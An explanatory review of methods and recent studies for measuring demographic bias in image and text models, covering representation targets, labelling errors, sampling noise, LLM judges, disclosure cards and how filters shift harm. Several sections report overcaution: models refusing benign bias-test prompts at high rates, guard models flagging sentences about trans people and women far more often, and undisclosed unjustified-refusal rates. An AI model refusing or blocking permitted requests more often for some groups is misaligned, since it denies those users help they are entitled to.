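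A second option is to match real-world shares. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this suits market research, while equal shares suit children's books. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that matching the workforce can make existing inequality seem natural. Matching also requires choosing which workforce to use. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, women are 44% of doctors in the United States and 53% in the European Union. Even within the United States, "cleaner" could mean janitors, about 29% of whom are women, or housekeepers, about 89% of whom are.

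The third option is to set the target according to context. In a picture of a particular army in a particular war, history limits who can appear. Google's Gemini broke those limits when it drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. This is often the most sensible target, but someone has to work it out for each request, which makes it hard to test on thousands of outputs.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that researchers should declare a target and report how far the outputs are from it, without calling any one target fair in general. This makes results easier to check but does not settle the disagreement about which target to use. The choice matters more because an operator can produce almost any share for a group by discarding outputs and sampling again.

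Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, provide an example of one model that passes under one target and fails under another. They generated 100 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open model from 2024:

| Occupation | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker | 55% | 82% | 5 points | 27 points |
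| Pilot | 2% | 9% | 48 points | 7 points |

The social workers are within sampling error of the equal-shares target but far below the workforce share. The pilots are close to the workforce share but far from equal shares.

The target can also change which model looks best. In the March 2026 benchmark, LlamaGen, a small open image model, had the most even gender shares of the ten models. Its shares were also the closest to those of the US workforce, but only the fourth closest to those of the EU workforce.

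### Errors in the labels

Most image studies use a program to label people, and even an accurate program can distort a rate. Suppose 10% of the people in a model's pictures are women, and the program labels 98% of the women and 95% of the men correctly. Let *p* be the true share of women, *a*<sub>*w*</sub> the accuracy for women and *a*<sub>*m*</sub> the accuracy for men. The measured share follows the same formula as the measured refusal rate:

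$$\hat{p}=a_w\,p+(1-a_m)(1-p)=0.98\times0.10+0.05\times0.90=14.3\%.$$

The mislabelled men add 4.5 points, because there are so many men to mislabel. Errors of this kind usually make a rare group look more common than it is, so they understate the imbalance. Teo and colleagues correct for them by solving the equation for *p*:

$$p=\frac{\hat{p}-(1-a_m)}{a_w+a_m-1}=\frac{0.143-0.05}{0.93}=10\%.$$

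They checked the correction against human labels for StyleGAN2, an older model that generates faces without a text prompt. People labelled 64.2% of its faces as women. A gender classifier with an average accuracy of 86% measured 53.2%, which would have made the model look almost balanced, and the correction raised this to 63.6%. A classifier with 97% accuracy measured 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%.

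The correction works only if the accuracy figures hold for the images being measured. If the program in the first example actually labelled 97% of men correctly, it would measure 12.5% women, and a correction that still assumed 95% would give 8.1%. The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides by a number below 1.

With more than two groups, the researcher needs to know how often the program mislabels members of each group as each of the others. Zhao and colleagues tested their program on 720 hand-labelled pictures, and it labelled 90% of skin tones correctly. But it labelled 2 of 240 light-skinned people and 8 of 240 people with medium skin as dark-skinned. If 80% of the people in a model's output had light skin, 18% medium and 2% dark, the program would label about 3.1% as dark-skinned, roughly one and a half times the true share.

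#### Inferring gender and race from appearance

No correction can fix a label that doesn't measure what it appears to measure. A generated person has no identity that researchers could check the label against. Nizam and Davis argue that racial categories depend on social context and that nobody can reliably infer them from appearance, so they measure skin tone instead. Gupta and Brown describe their gender labels as a proxy for how viewers perceive a person. Programs with only two gender labels can't count non-binary people.

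The best defence of these labels is that viewers judge by appearance too. If every engineer in a textbook looks like a man, the pictures can discourage girls whatever identity the artist had in mind. On this view, a label should match what viewers would see, and researchers should describe it as perceived appearance.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Comparing skin tone in the output with the workforce can also mean using race as a proxy, because official statistics don't record skin tone. Zhao and colleagues treated non-Hispanic white workers as light-skinned, Black workers as dark-skinned and everyone else as in between, a simplification they acknowledge.

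### Recent results for images

Balestri tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in January 2026. He sent each model four requests, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each. In both models' pictures, more than 96% of the people looked white. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a result this extreme, since they tend to inflate small groups. Gemini produced more women than men and GPT did the opposite, so pooling their results would have hidden much of the gender skew. The requests were all in English, and the results might differ in other languages.

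The older open models in Gupta and Brown's study produced mostly pictures of men. Across 20 occupations and 8,000 pictures, the share of men was 77% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, 81% for SDXL and 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so newer versions were not steadily more balanced. The labelling program was checked against one of the researchers on only 50 pictures and agreed on 48, but ordinary labelling errors could not make an even split look like 76% men. Even in the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown chose as historically female, 58% of the pictures showed men. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), all 50 of SDXL's pictures of doctors showed men.

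Gupta and Brown also suggest that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is less biased, but the evidence is weak. They compared it with the open models on five occupations chosen because the open models were most skewed on them, which favours any other model. The share of men they report for it, 68.5%, can't be right for a sample of 100 pictures.

#### Models that both read and draw images

The March 2026 benchmark focused on seven open models that both interpret and generate images, and compared them with three that only generate images. With two genders, pairwise disparity is the difference between the shares of men and women. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for the seven models that do both and from 0.58 to 0.74 for the three that only generate. A 99–1 split gives a disparity of 0.98, and a split of roughly 79–21 gives 0.58. Chance contributes little to these figures, since a model equally likely to draw a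 man or a woman would average about 0.06 with 160 pictures per occupation.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two types of model a "generation gap". Each of the seven combined models had a larger gender imbalance than any of the three image-only models. This doesn't show that combining the two abilities causes the imbalance, because three is a small comparison group and the models also differ in training data and size. The models tested were small enough to run on a home computer, rather than the leading commercial systems.

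A model could be fair at reading images and still be unfair at drawing them. Harmon, one of the combined models, had the best score for recognising occupations equally well across groups of people, but the gender disparity in its own pictures was 0.90.

The benchmark's combined scores exaggerate differences between models. For balance in generated images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 273 and BLIP3-o scored 35, although Stable Diffusion's underlying imbalance was only 28% lower. The formula puts the imbalance in an exponent, which turns moderate differences into large ones, so the individual disparities are safer to compare.

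Default shares also don't show whether users can get a different kind of person by asking. Zhao and colleagues took each model's ten most stereotyped combinations of occupation and appearance and requested people who broke the stereotype. LlamaGen succeeded 55 percentage points less often on these requests than on stereotyped ones, even though its default gender shares were the most even. For BLIP3-o, whose defaults were the most uneven, the difference was 7 points. An audit therefore needs both requests that specify the person and requests that leave details open. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) uses both with 27 image systems, including the recent GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. It specifies the person's group, sex and job in 30,240 pictures and leaves out at least one of these in about 21,000 more.

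### Recent results for text

van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models wrote more than 1.5 million profiles, each with fields for gender and ethnicity. This removes the need to guess from appearance, but it also makes the model think of an ethnicity for everyone, which an ordinary request for a story might not.

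The analysis separates two patterns that are hard to tell apart from an average alone. Suppose women are 30% of the workers in one occupation and 70% in another. A model that shows 20% and 60% women has shifted towards men in both. A model that shows 10% and 90% has exaggerated the difference between the occupations, although its average is still 50%. All four language models exaggerated in this way, usually giving most workers in an occupation the same gender. The Stable Diffusion models shifted towards men, even in many occupations where most workers are women.

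The profiles underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Nearly all the housekeepers in the profiles were Hispanic. Part of the shortfall in white workers may arise because official statistics can count the same person as both white and Hispanic, while the models gave people more than one label much less often.

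These results are the opposite of Balestri's, in which almost everyone pictured looked white. The models differ, and so do the requests, since only the requests for profiles required an ethnicity. A finding that AI systems overrepresent white people in pictures can't be assumed to hold for text.

### Stories for a user with a photograph

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a user's appearance changes the characters a model invents. Many earlier tests showed models a photograph and asked about the person in it, for instance whether she was a chief executive or a secretary. They increasingly refuse such questions. On samples from four earlier benchmarks, GPT-5 refused 49–97% of prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100%, which left few answers to compare.

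The August 2026 study avoided this by making the photograph background information. The user wrote "I've attached my photo" and asked for a story about an imaginary person. None of the five models in the refusal check refused any of the new prompts. This design allows researchers to compare what models write for different users, but it doesn't test whether refusals differ between groups. The old refusals may have been appropriate, since nobody can tell a person's job from their face.

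Hirota and colleagues used 500 photographs per group and matched the groups on other characteristics, such as age. A language model then extracted each character's job, university subject and other traits. The main score uses total variation to measure how far each trait was from being equally common across groups of users:

| Model | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
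| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Average of 16 open models | 34.6 | 24.0 |

Even an unbiased model would score above 0, because a job that appeared in only ten stories would miss an even split between men and women by about 12 points on average by chance. The direction of the differences is stronger evidence of bias. Characters were more often mechanics when the user was a man and nurses when the user was a woman. Black users got more stories about health workers, and white users got more about lawyers. GPT-4o's choices of university subject also followed gender stereotypes.

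In the study's two other tasks, models explained academic terms and answered exam questions. A language model judged which group's explanation was more technical. Average scores were 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exams. Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended. That is plausible, but the three scores measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. A model's score on one task also poorly predicted its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

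The story scores leave out the characters' gender and race, because users may reasonably want characters like themselves. This makes the cause of the job gap harder to identify. Given a photograph of a woman, a model might write about a woman and make her a nurse because it associates women with nursing. The user's gender would then affect the job only through the character's gender. Comparing the jobs of female characters in stories for men and for women would show whether the user's appearance has any further effect.

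## How far a measured gap can be trusted

Measured refusal rates will almost always differ between groups, even if the model treats them all alike, because each rate is estimated from a limited number of answers. Suppose ten groups have the same true refusal rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each one on its own set of 100 prompts. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 9 percentage points above the lowest. With only two groups, the expected gap is about 3 points.

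### Allowing for chance

Those figures come from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a true rate *p* and *n* prompts, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest rates is about 3.1 standard errors with ten groups and 1.1 with two. Halving it takes four times as many prompts. To get it below 1 point with ten groups, the researcher would need about 8,500 prompts per group.

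Other measures of disparity have the same problem as the highest rate minus the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarising differences between groups, including ratios and the average distance from the mean, and all six exaggerated the true differences in simulations. The exaggeration is greatest when groups are small, so a model could look more unequal by language than by age only because the test covered 40 languages but only 15 age bands. Leaving out the smallest groups would reduce the noise, but those groups may most need an audit.

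Lum and colleagues recommend estimating the noise and subtracting it. The researcher calculates the variance of the groups' measured rates, then subtracts the average squared standard error:

$$\text{corrected variance}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g}(\hat r_g-\bar r)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\text{SE}_g^2 ,$$

where *K* is the number of groups, *r̂*<sub>*g*</sub> is a group's measured rate and *r̄* is the average of those rates. In the example, chance alone gives a variance of about 9 (in squared percentage points), so the corrected value is close to zero. If the measured variance were 25, the corrected value would be 16, and the groups' true rates would typically differ from their average by about 4 points.

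This formula assumes that each group's errors are independent. With paired prompts they aren't, because a provocative request can raise every group's refusal rate at once. Resampling whole prompts works better for paired tests. A computer draws prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the gap. Repeating this process thousands of times shows how much the gap varies.

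Resampling must keep all of a prompt's answers together, including repeated answers for the same group. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts ten times each, always refusing ten of the prompts and never refusing the rest. The 1,000 answers contain no more information about how it would treat new prompts than one answer per prompt would. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the refusal rate instead of 3.

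Resampling works well for the signed gap between two groups, but it can fail badly for summaries of many groups, because each new sample adds a second round of chance variation to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a classifier worked equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. The usual 95% intervals never included zero, even after subtracting one round of chance variation, but 99.7% of them did after subtracting both. For a classifier that predicted high incomes from US census data, the usual method indicated clear differences by race and age in how often the classifier recognised high earners, but the corrected method could not rule out that there were no differences.

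A simpler check for the gap between the highest and lowest groups is to repeatedly shuffle the group labels among the answers to each prompt. Shuffling breaks any link between group and answer, so any gap that remains is due to chance. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled gaps, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Researchers also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make. Suppose a model treats ten groups alike. Each pair of groups still has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference at the usual threshold, so a researcher who tests all 45 pairs has a better than even chance of finding at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. In the example, two groups would then have to differ by about 14 points before the difference counted as evidence. The number of comparisons should include those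 the researchers made but didn't publish.

Tests with stricter significance thresholds miss more real gaps. Even at the usual threshold, if the true rates were 10% and 15%, a test with 100 separate prompts per group would detect the difference only about one time in five. A small audit that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

### The choice of prompts

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts. Vladimirova and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompts matters with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The prompts described a man or woman, Christian or Muslim, who worked or was applying for work as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. The model wrote a job applicant's profile, a story, an account of a workplace incident or a memo for a human resources (HR) department. They collected 3,200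 answers and counted those containing any of 12 words they associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive" and "fanatical". The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest rates in percentage points.

| Type of prompt | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 9.5 |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 11.5 |
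| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 |

If an auditor flagged any group with a rate above 5%, an audit that used only stories would flag all four groups, and one that used only HR memos would flag none. The memo rates are averages across two settings for how random the model's word choice is. At the less random setting, the rate for Muslim men was 7%.

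The 5% rule measures how common the listed words are, not whether the model treats groups differently. The list includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", which fit into many stories. Every prompt that described a person gave a gender and religion, so the experiment can't show how often these words would have appeared without those details. The high rates for stories may reflect how the model writes fiction more than what it associates with any of the four groups.

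The size of the gap and the group with the highest rate also depended on the type of prompt. But each percentage is based on 200 answers to only 20 different prompts. Even if those answers were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points for stories and 2 for memos. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 11.5-point gap in accounts of workplace incidents, where Muslim men fared worst. An auditor who averaged all four types of prompt would have reported a gap of only 5 points.

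A measured gap can also depend on the model's randomness setting. In May 2026, Vladimirova and colleagues told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and had it guess which was which. In one version, they added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked travelling. At the less random setting, the model chose Elena as the manager in 25 of 50 answers and Philippe in 13. At the more random setting, it chose Elena in 13 and Philippe in 14, so Elena's lead disappeared. The researchers describe this as a reversal, but Philippe's lead of one answer means little.

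Rewording a question about the same stereotype can change the result. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight small open models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test about social stereotypes. The text for each question gave too little information to answer it, so the right answer was "unknown". On average, the models' bias towards stereotypes was about twice as strong when questions were worded negatively as when they were worded neutrally or positively. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B's answers tended to fit the stereotype with negative wording (a score of 28) and to go against it with the other wording (−13).

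On a second, open-ended test, all eight models gave more harmful answers when the stereotype was worded positively. Since neither wording is always the stricter test, an audit needs both. Separate results are also more informative than an average, which would be about 7 for Llama's disability scores and would hide most of the problem.

### The scorer

Any program or person that scores the answers can introduce a gap or hide one. Word lists and keyword searches for refusals both ignore context. The word list in the Qwen experiment would count "quiet office" as a stereotype and miss a story whose plot relies on a stereotype.

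LLM judges take more account of context, but irrelevant details can influence them, including the order of the answers. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If group A's answer always comes first, it will win 60% of comparisons and group B's will win 40%, a 20-point gap caused only by the order. Showing the judge every pair in both orders cancels this effect, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the judge prefers long answers and the model writes longer ones for group A.

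Telling the judge which group got which answer can also distort its ratings, so OpenAI's researchers hid that information from GPT-4o in their study of names. Hiding it is difficult when the answer reveals the group, for example by mentioning the user's mosque. Removing such details makes the scoring fairer but may remove the stereotype the researcher wanted to measure.

Judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a language model graded how evenly models answered pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders and found that the two disagreed about some pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. Neither interpretation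 is clearly wrong, but they can give the same model different scores. A researcher can test whether a gap depends on the judge's interpretation by rewording the instructions and checking whether the gap remains.

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of stereotyped answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 42% of those answers, and the researcher will notice a problem. If they miss the same ones, they will agree about all of them. This is a risk because many models learn from similar text, and a judge may find a stereotype unremarkable for the same reason that the tested model produced it. The risk is greater when the same judge chooses which answers to rewrite and then grades the rewrites.

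Researchers usually check the judge against human ratings, but people disagree too. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research showing that ratings vary with the raters' backgrounds and instructions. Suppose eight of ten raters see nothing wrong with an answer, but the two who belong to the group it describes find it demeaning. A majority vote would label the answer harmless, and a judge that matched the vote would appear accurate. Researchers should therefore report who the raters were and how often they disagreed, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each group, as with refusal detectors.

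### Artificial tests and ordinary use

A gap can be statistically sound and accurately scored but still show little about what users experience. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common artificial tests predict gender bias in more realistic tasks. One test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and measured whether the model linked "he" to the physician more readily than it linked "she". Another gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next.

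For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories about children who grew up to have various jobs, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers call such tests RUTEd evaluations, short for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". The model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the realistic tasks.

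Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another. A company that wants to use a model for bedtime stories therefore can't rely on the model's results for English exercises, even though both tasks involve writing short texts about people with jobs. Adding one realistic task to a set of artificial tests would not be enough.

This is good evidence against choosing a model based on artificial tests alone. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of test are unrelated, because with only seven models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.75 to stand out clearly from chance. The study also covered only gender and occupation. The researchers argue plausibly that stereotyped stories could affect what children think they can become, but they measured only the stories.

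Realistic tasks can also differ from what people type. OpenAI's study of names came closer by using the opening messages of real chats, but outside researchers usually can't get such data. They could instead ask people from the relevant groups to write requests in their own words.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that fairness results seldom build on one another because researchers leave out details that could change them. They propose a Fairness Card, a standard report to accompany a model or product release, or a paper claiming an improvement in fairness. It would state:

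- which version was tested, and whether it was the bare model or the served system
- the intended uses, the harms considered and the groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women
- the prompts, their paraphrases, the randomness settings and the number of answers per prompt
- how the answers were scored, and what result would count as a failure
- refusal rates for each group, and whether the other scores include refusals
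- what the developer did to reduce bias, what that made worse, and how it will monitor the system after release

Academic papers could use a shorter version. Companies could withhold private data, but would have to describe the test and explain what they withheld.

Reporting refusals by group would expose gaps that ordinary bias scores miss, but a complete card can still contain a poor test. The card that Vladimirova and colleagues filled in for Qwen uses the 5% rule, which can fail a model that treats every group alike. A card for an invented chatbot flags a refusal gap above 10 points, but with ten groups and 100 prompts per group, a gap that size could often arise by chance.

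#### What developers report in 2026

According to Fortune (2025), Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House in 2023 to discuss risks "such as fairness and bias" in their reports on major new models. The companies could still choose their own tests, and the results are hard to compare. Vladimirova and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentions a BBQ evaluation, while DeepSeek's report on its third model has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

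OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, but it gives this result only for all requests together. It does give separate safety scores for users under 18, which shows that a company can report results for a particular group of users. However, those scores measure how well the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, so they can't show whether it wrongly refuses teenagers' harmless requests more often than adults'.

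OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the additional safeguards in its products. This is useful for studying the model itself, but a Fairness Card for a product would also have to cover those safeguards, because they can change the results. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved some of the model's results.

The bias evaluations in Anthropic's system cards cover political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. The even-handedness evaluation compares political viewpoints, and BBQ concerns the people described in a question. Neither measures whether Claude refuses Black users more often than white users. BBQ's questions are also unrealistic, a weakness that Lum and colleagues criticise. Hardly anyone would ask an assistant to guess whether an unspecified boy or girl is better at maths. Lum and colleagues didn't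 include BBQ in their own experiment, so how well it predicts bias in realistic tasks remains uncertain.

Anthropic's headline results for refusals are also overall figures, such as its report that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. An overall rate can hide a gap even in a test designed to compare two sides. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article about the 2025 political test, gives refusal rates of 3–5% for Claude models and 9% for Llama 4. A rate of 5% could mean a model refused 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other.

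Google's figures are even less informative about how often its models refuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives the change in unjustified refusals since Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not how common they are. It also combines several languages into one safety score, which could hide a problem in any of them. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the September 2026 model card, describes unjustified refusals as "low". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't break down any of these refusal results by user group.

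#### Would better reporting reduce harm?

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that developers need comparable measurements to know whether a change to training data, post-training or product decisions has reduced unfairness. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might come from using different prompts, or from a model that produces fewer stereotypes because it refuses some groups more often. They are answering the possible objection that a new form to fill in would do little about unfairness, because unfairness comes from those three sources.

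One objection to a standard disclosure card is that it could become a box-ticking exercise and make a disputed definition of fairness look objective. Its proponents reply that the card standardises what developers disclose but leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can see and challenge the choices developers make. They accept that a company could still select flattering prompts, and that the cards would need independent scrutiny and other incentives to work.

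The reply makes a good case that measurement is necessary, but it doesn't show that publishing the measurements would lead companies to act on them. A company could publish a complete card showing a large refusal gap and leave it unchanged. Its customers and regulators would at least know about the gap, which they can't learn from an overall refusal rate.

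## What blocking filters do to a gap

An output filter usually applies the same rules to every answer, whoever asked. It can make stereotyped answers rare for everyone, but it can't add good answers, and it may leave one group without an answer more often than another.

### A filter that ignores the user's group

Let *p*(*y*|*g*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* to a user from group *g*, and let *a*(*y*) be the probability that the filter lets *y* through. The outputs that reach group *g* then have the distribution

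$$q(y\mid g)=\frac{p(y\mid g)\,a(y)}{Z_g}, \qquad Z_g=\sum_y p(y\mid g)\,a(y).$$

*Z*<sub>*g*</sub> is the share of the group's answers that pass the filter, so the filter blocks the remaining 1 − *Z*<sub>*g*</sub>. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, without user groups, for filters that remove toxic text.

To compare groups A and B, take any two outputs that can pass, such as a stereotyped answer *s* and a good answer *h*. The odds of getting *s* rather than *h* differ between the groups by the factor

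$$\frac{q(s\mid B)/q(h\mid B)}{q(s\mid A)/q(h\mid A)}=\frac{p(s\mid B)/p(h\mid B)}{p(s\mid A)/p(h\mid A)}.$$

Every *a* and every *Z* cancels. The filter makes stereotyped answers rarer by the same factor for both groups, so filtering doesn't change this odds ratio. Only a filter that blocks every stereotyped answer would remove that disparity, and even then the same equation would hold for good and mediocre answers.

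Suppose the model's answers are 70% good, 20% mediocre and 10% stereotyped for group A, and 50%, 30% and 20% for group B. The filter blocks 90% of stereotyped answers and nothing else. Per 100 requests, users get:

| Result | Group A, no filter | Group A, filter | Group B, no filter | Group B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Mediocre answer | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
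| Stereotyped answer | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Blocked | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Among delivered answers, the share with stereotypes falls to 1.1% for group A (1 of 91) and 2.4% for group B (2 of 82). The odds of a stereotyped answer rather than a good one are 2.8 times as high for group B, the same as without the filter. The filter turns the 10-point gap in stereotyped answers into a 1-point gap in those answers and a 9-point gap in blocked requests.

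An audit that discarded blocked requests would miss most of this. Blocking gives neither group any more good answers, but good answers make up 76.9% of what group A still receives and 61.0% of what group B still receives, so the audit would report that the quality gap had narrowed from 20 points to 16.

Vladimirova and colleagues call this kind of change "harm shifting". They cite Khorramrouz and Levy's study of abusive requests as evidence that safety layers can create disparities even when the model stays the same. The study is weak evidence for this, because the refusals it recorded could have come from the models themselves.

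The filter may still be worth having. It blocks 18 stereotyped answers per 100 requests from group B and 9 per 100 from group A, so group B benefits more if a stereotyped answer is worse than no answer. But if the stereotype is a passing remark in an otherwise useful answer about a medicine, losing the whole answer could be worse than seeing the remark.

#### Trying again after a block

In the table, a block ends the request. If the system instead asks the model for new answers until one passes, every request gets an answer, and the shares among delivered answers apply to all requests. Good answers rise from 70% to 76.9% of requests for group A and from 50% to 61.0% for group B. The access gap becomes a small difference in waiting time, because group A's requests take 1.10 attempts on average and group B's take 1.22.

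Welbl and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The system generated up to four continuations of an opening text and stopped at the first with a very low toxicity score. If none qualified, it returned the least toxic of the four. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each opening, with and without the filter. For non-toxic openings, the share with at least one continuation scored as toxic fell from 44% without the filter to 5% with it. For toxic openings, the share fell from 87% to 31%.

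New attempts help only if the model's answers to the same request vary. In the example, if every attempt at a group B request had a 20% chance of producing a stereotype, about 0.1% of the group's requests would still be blocked after four attempts. But suppose a fifth of group B's requests and a tenth of group A's produced a stereotype every time, and the rest never did. After four attempts, the filter would still block about 13% of group B's requests and 7% of group A's.

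### Choosing outputs to meet a target

A system can do more by generating several outputs and selecting among them to reach a chosen target. This works especially well for representation rates because the group is visible in the output. For example, a filter can check whether a picture shows a woman without any information about the user.

Suppose women appear in 10% of a model's pictures of engineers, and the operator wants 50%. The system can keep every picture of a woman and one in nine of the pictures of men. Out of 90 pictures, it would keep 9 of women and 9 of men, so the model has to generate five pictures, on average, for each one delivered. In general, raising a share from *s* to a target *t* takes at least *t*/*s* generated pictures per delivered picture. Raising a 1% share to half would take at least 50. Selection can't raise the share of a group that never appears in the model's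 pictures.

Hao and colleagues propose a version of this for batches of pictures. If a model returns eight pictures of men and two of women, the system discards three of the pictures of men at random and generates new ones until the batch is evenly split. If women make up 20% of the model's output, the system would have to generate 15 more pictures on average to get the three replacements.

They recommend applying the rule to each prompt separately, because the gender imbalance in their image model changed direction depending on the subject. Masculine-looking people were more common overall and for violent prompts, but feminine-looking people were more common for sexual ones. Boosting feminine-looking people across all prompts would have made the sexual images more unequal.

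The labeling program's errors also carry over into selection. The program in the earlier example labels 98% of women and 95% of men correctly. If 10% of the people pictured are women, nearly a third of those it labels as women are men. If the system then selects pictures until half are labeled "woman", the operator's dashboard would show an even split, but only about 34% of the delivered pictures would show a woman.

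Selection also does not change how the model depicts the people selected. If nine in ten of the women the model generates are young, nine in ten of the women added by selection will be young too, unless the system also selects for age, which requires even more samples.

The same method could reduce gaps between users. If women who ask for a story get a doctor as the main character 10% of the time, and men 40% of the time, a system could select stories so that both groups get a doctor half the time. The cancellation in the formula would no longer apply because the selection rule would differ between the groups. The system would have to discard far more of the stories written for women, drawing five for each one it kept, compared with 1.25 for men.

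### Filters that make more mistakes about some groups

In the first example, the filter never blocks an acceptable answer. Real filters do, and they may block more of them for one group even without using any information about the user. For example, a trans user's questions may lead to answers that mention trans people, and a filter may block those answers because of that mention.

Suppose the filter also blocks 2% of group A's good and mediocre answers and 5% of group B's. Good answers fall to 68.6% of requests for group A and 47.5% for group B, which widens the gap from 20 points to 21. Now suppose the company fixes the model so that only 1% of answers are stereotyped in either group. The filter would still block 2.9% of group A's answers and 5.9% of group B's, and this gap would come entirely from the filter, because the model would treat both groups alike.

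#### Identity words

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on web sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic system MD-Judge. The table shows how often each model flagged a sentence as unsafe. The last row shows how often a sentence contained a word from a sexual vocabulary list that AI developers have used to clean training data.

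| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

These rates are so high because every sentence had already triggered at least one of four filters that developers use on training data. The guard models also received each sentence as if a user had typed it. For both reasons, these are not error rates for an assistant's answers.

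Sexual content is another possible explanation for the gaps. The last row shows that more of the sentences about trans people contained sexual words, so more of them may have been pornographic. Suppose a guard model flagged only sentences with listed words, and flagged the same share of them for both groups. Llama Guard's rate of 21.5% for cisgender people would then imply a rate of 34.0% for trans people, which leaves about 4 points of its 17-point gap unexplained. The same calculation gives 52% for MD-Judge and 69% for Qwen3Guard, so a difference in sexual content could account for their entire gaps between cisgender and trans people. It can't fully account for the gap between men and women in any of the three models, though the sentences about women may also have been more explicit.

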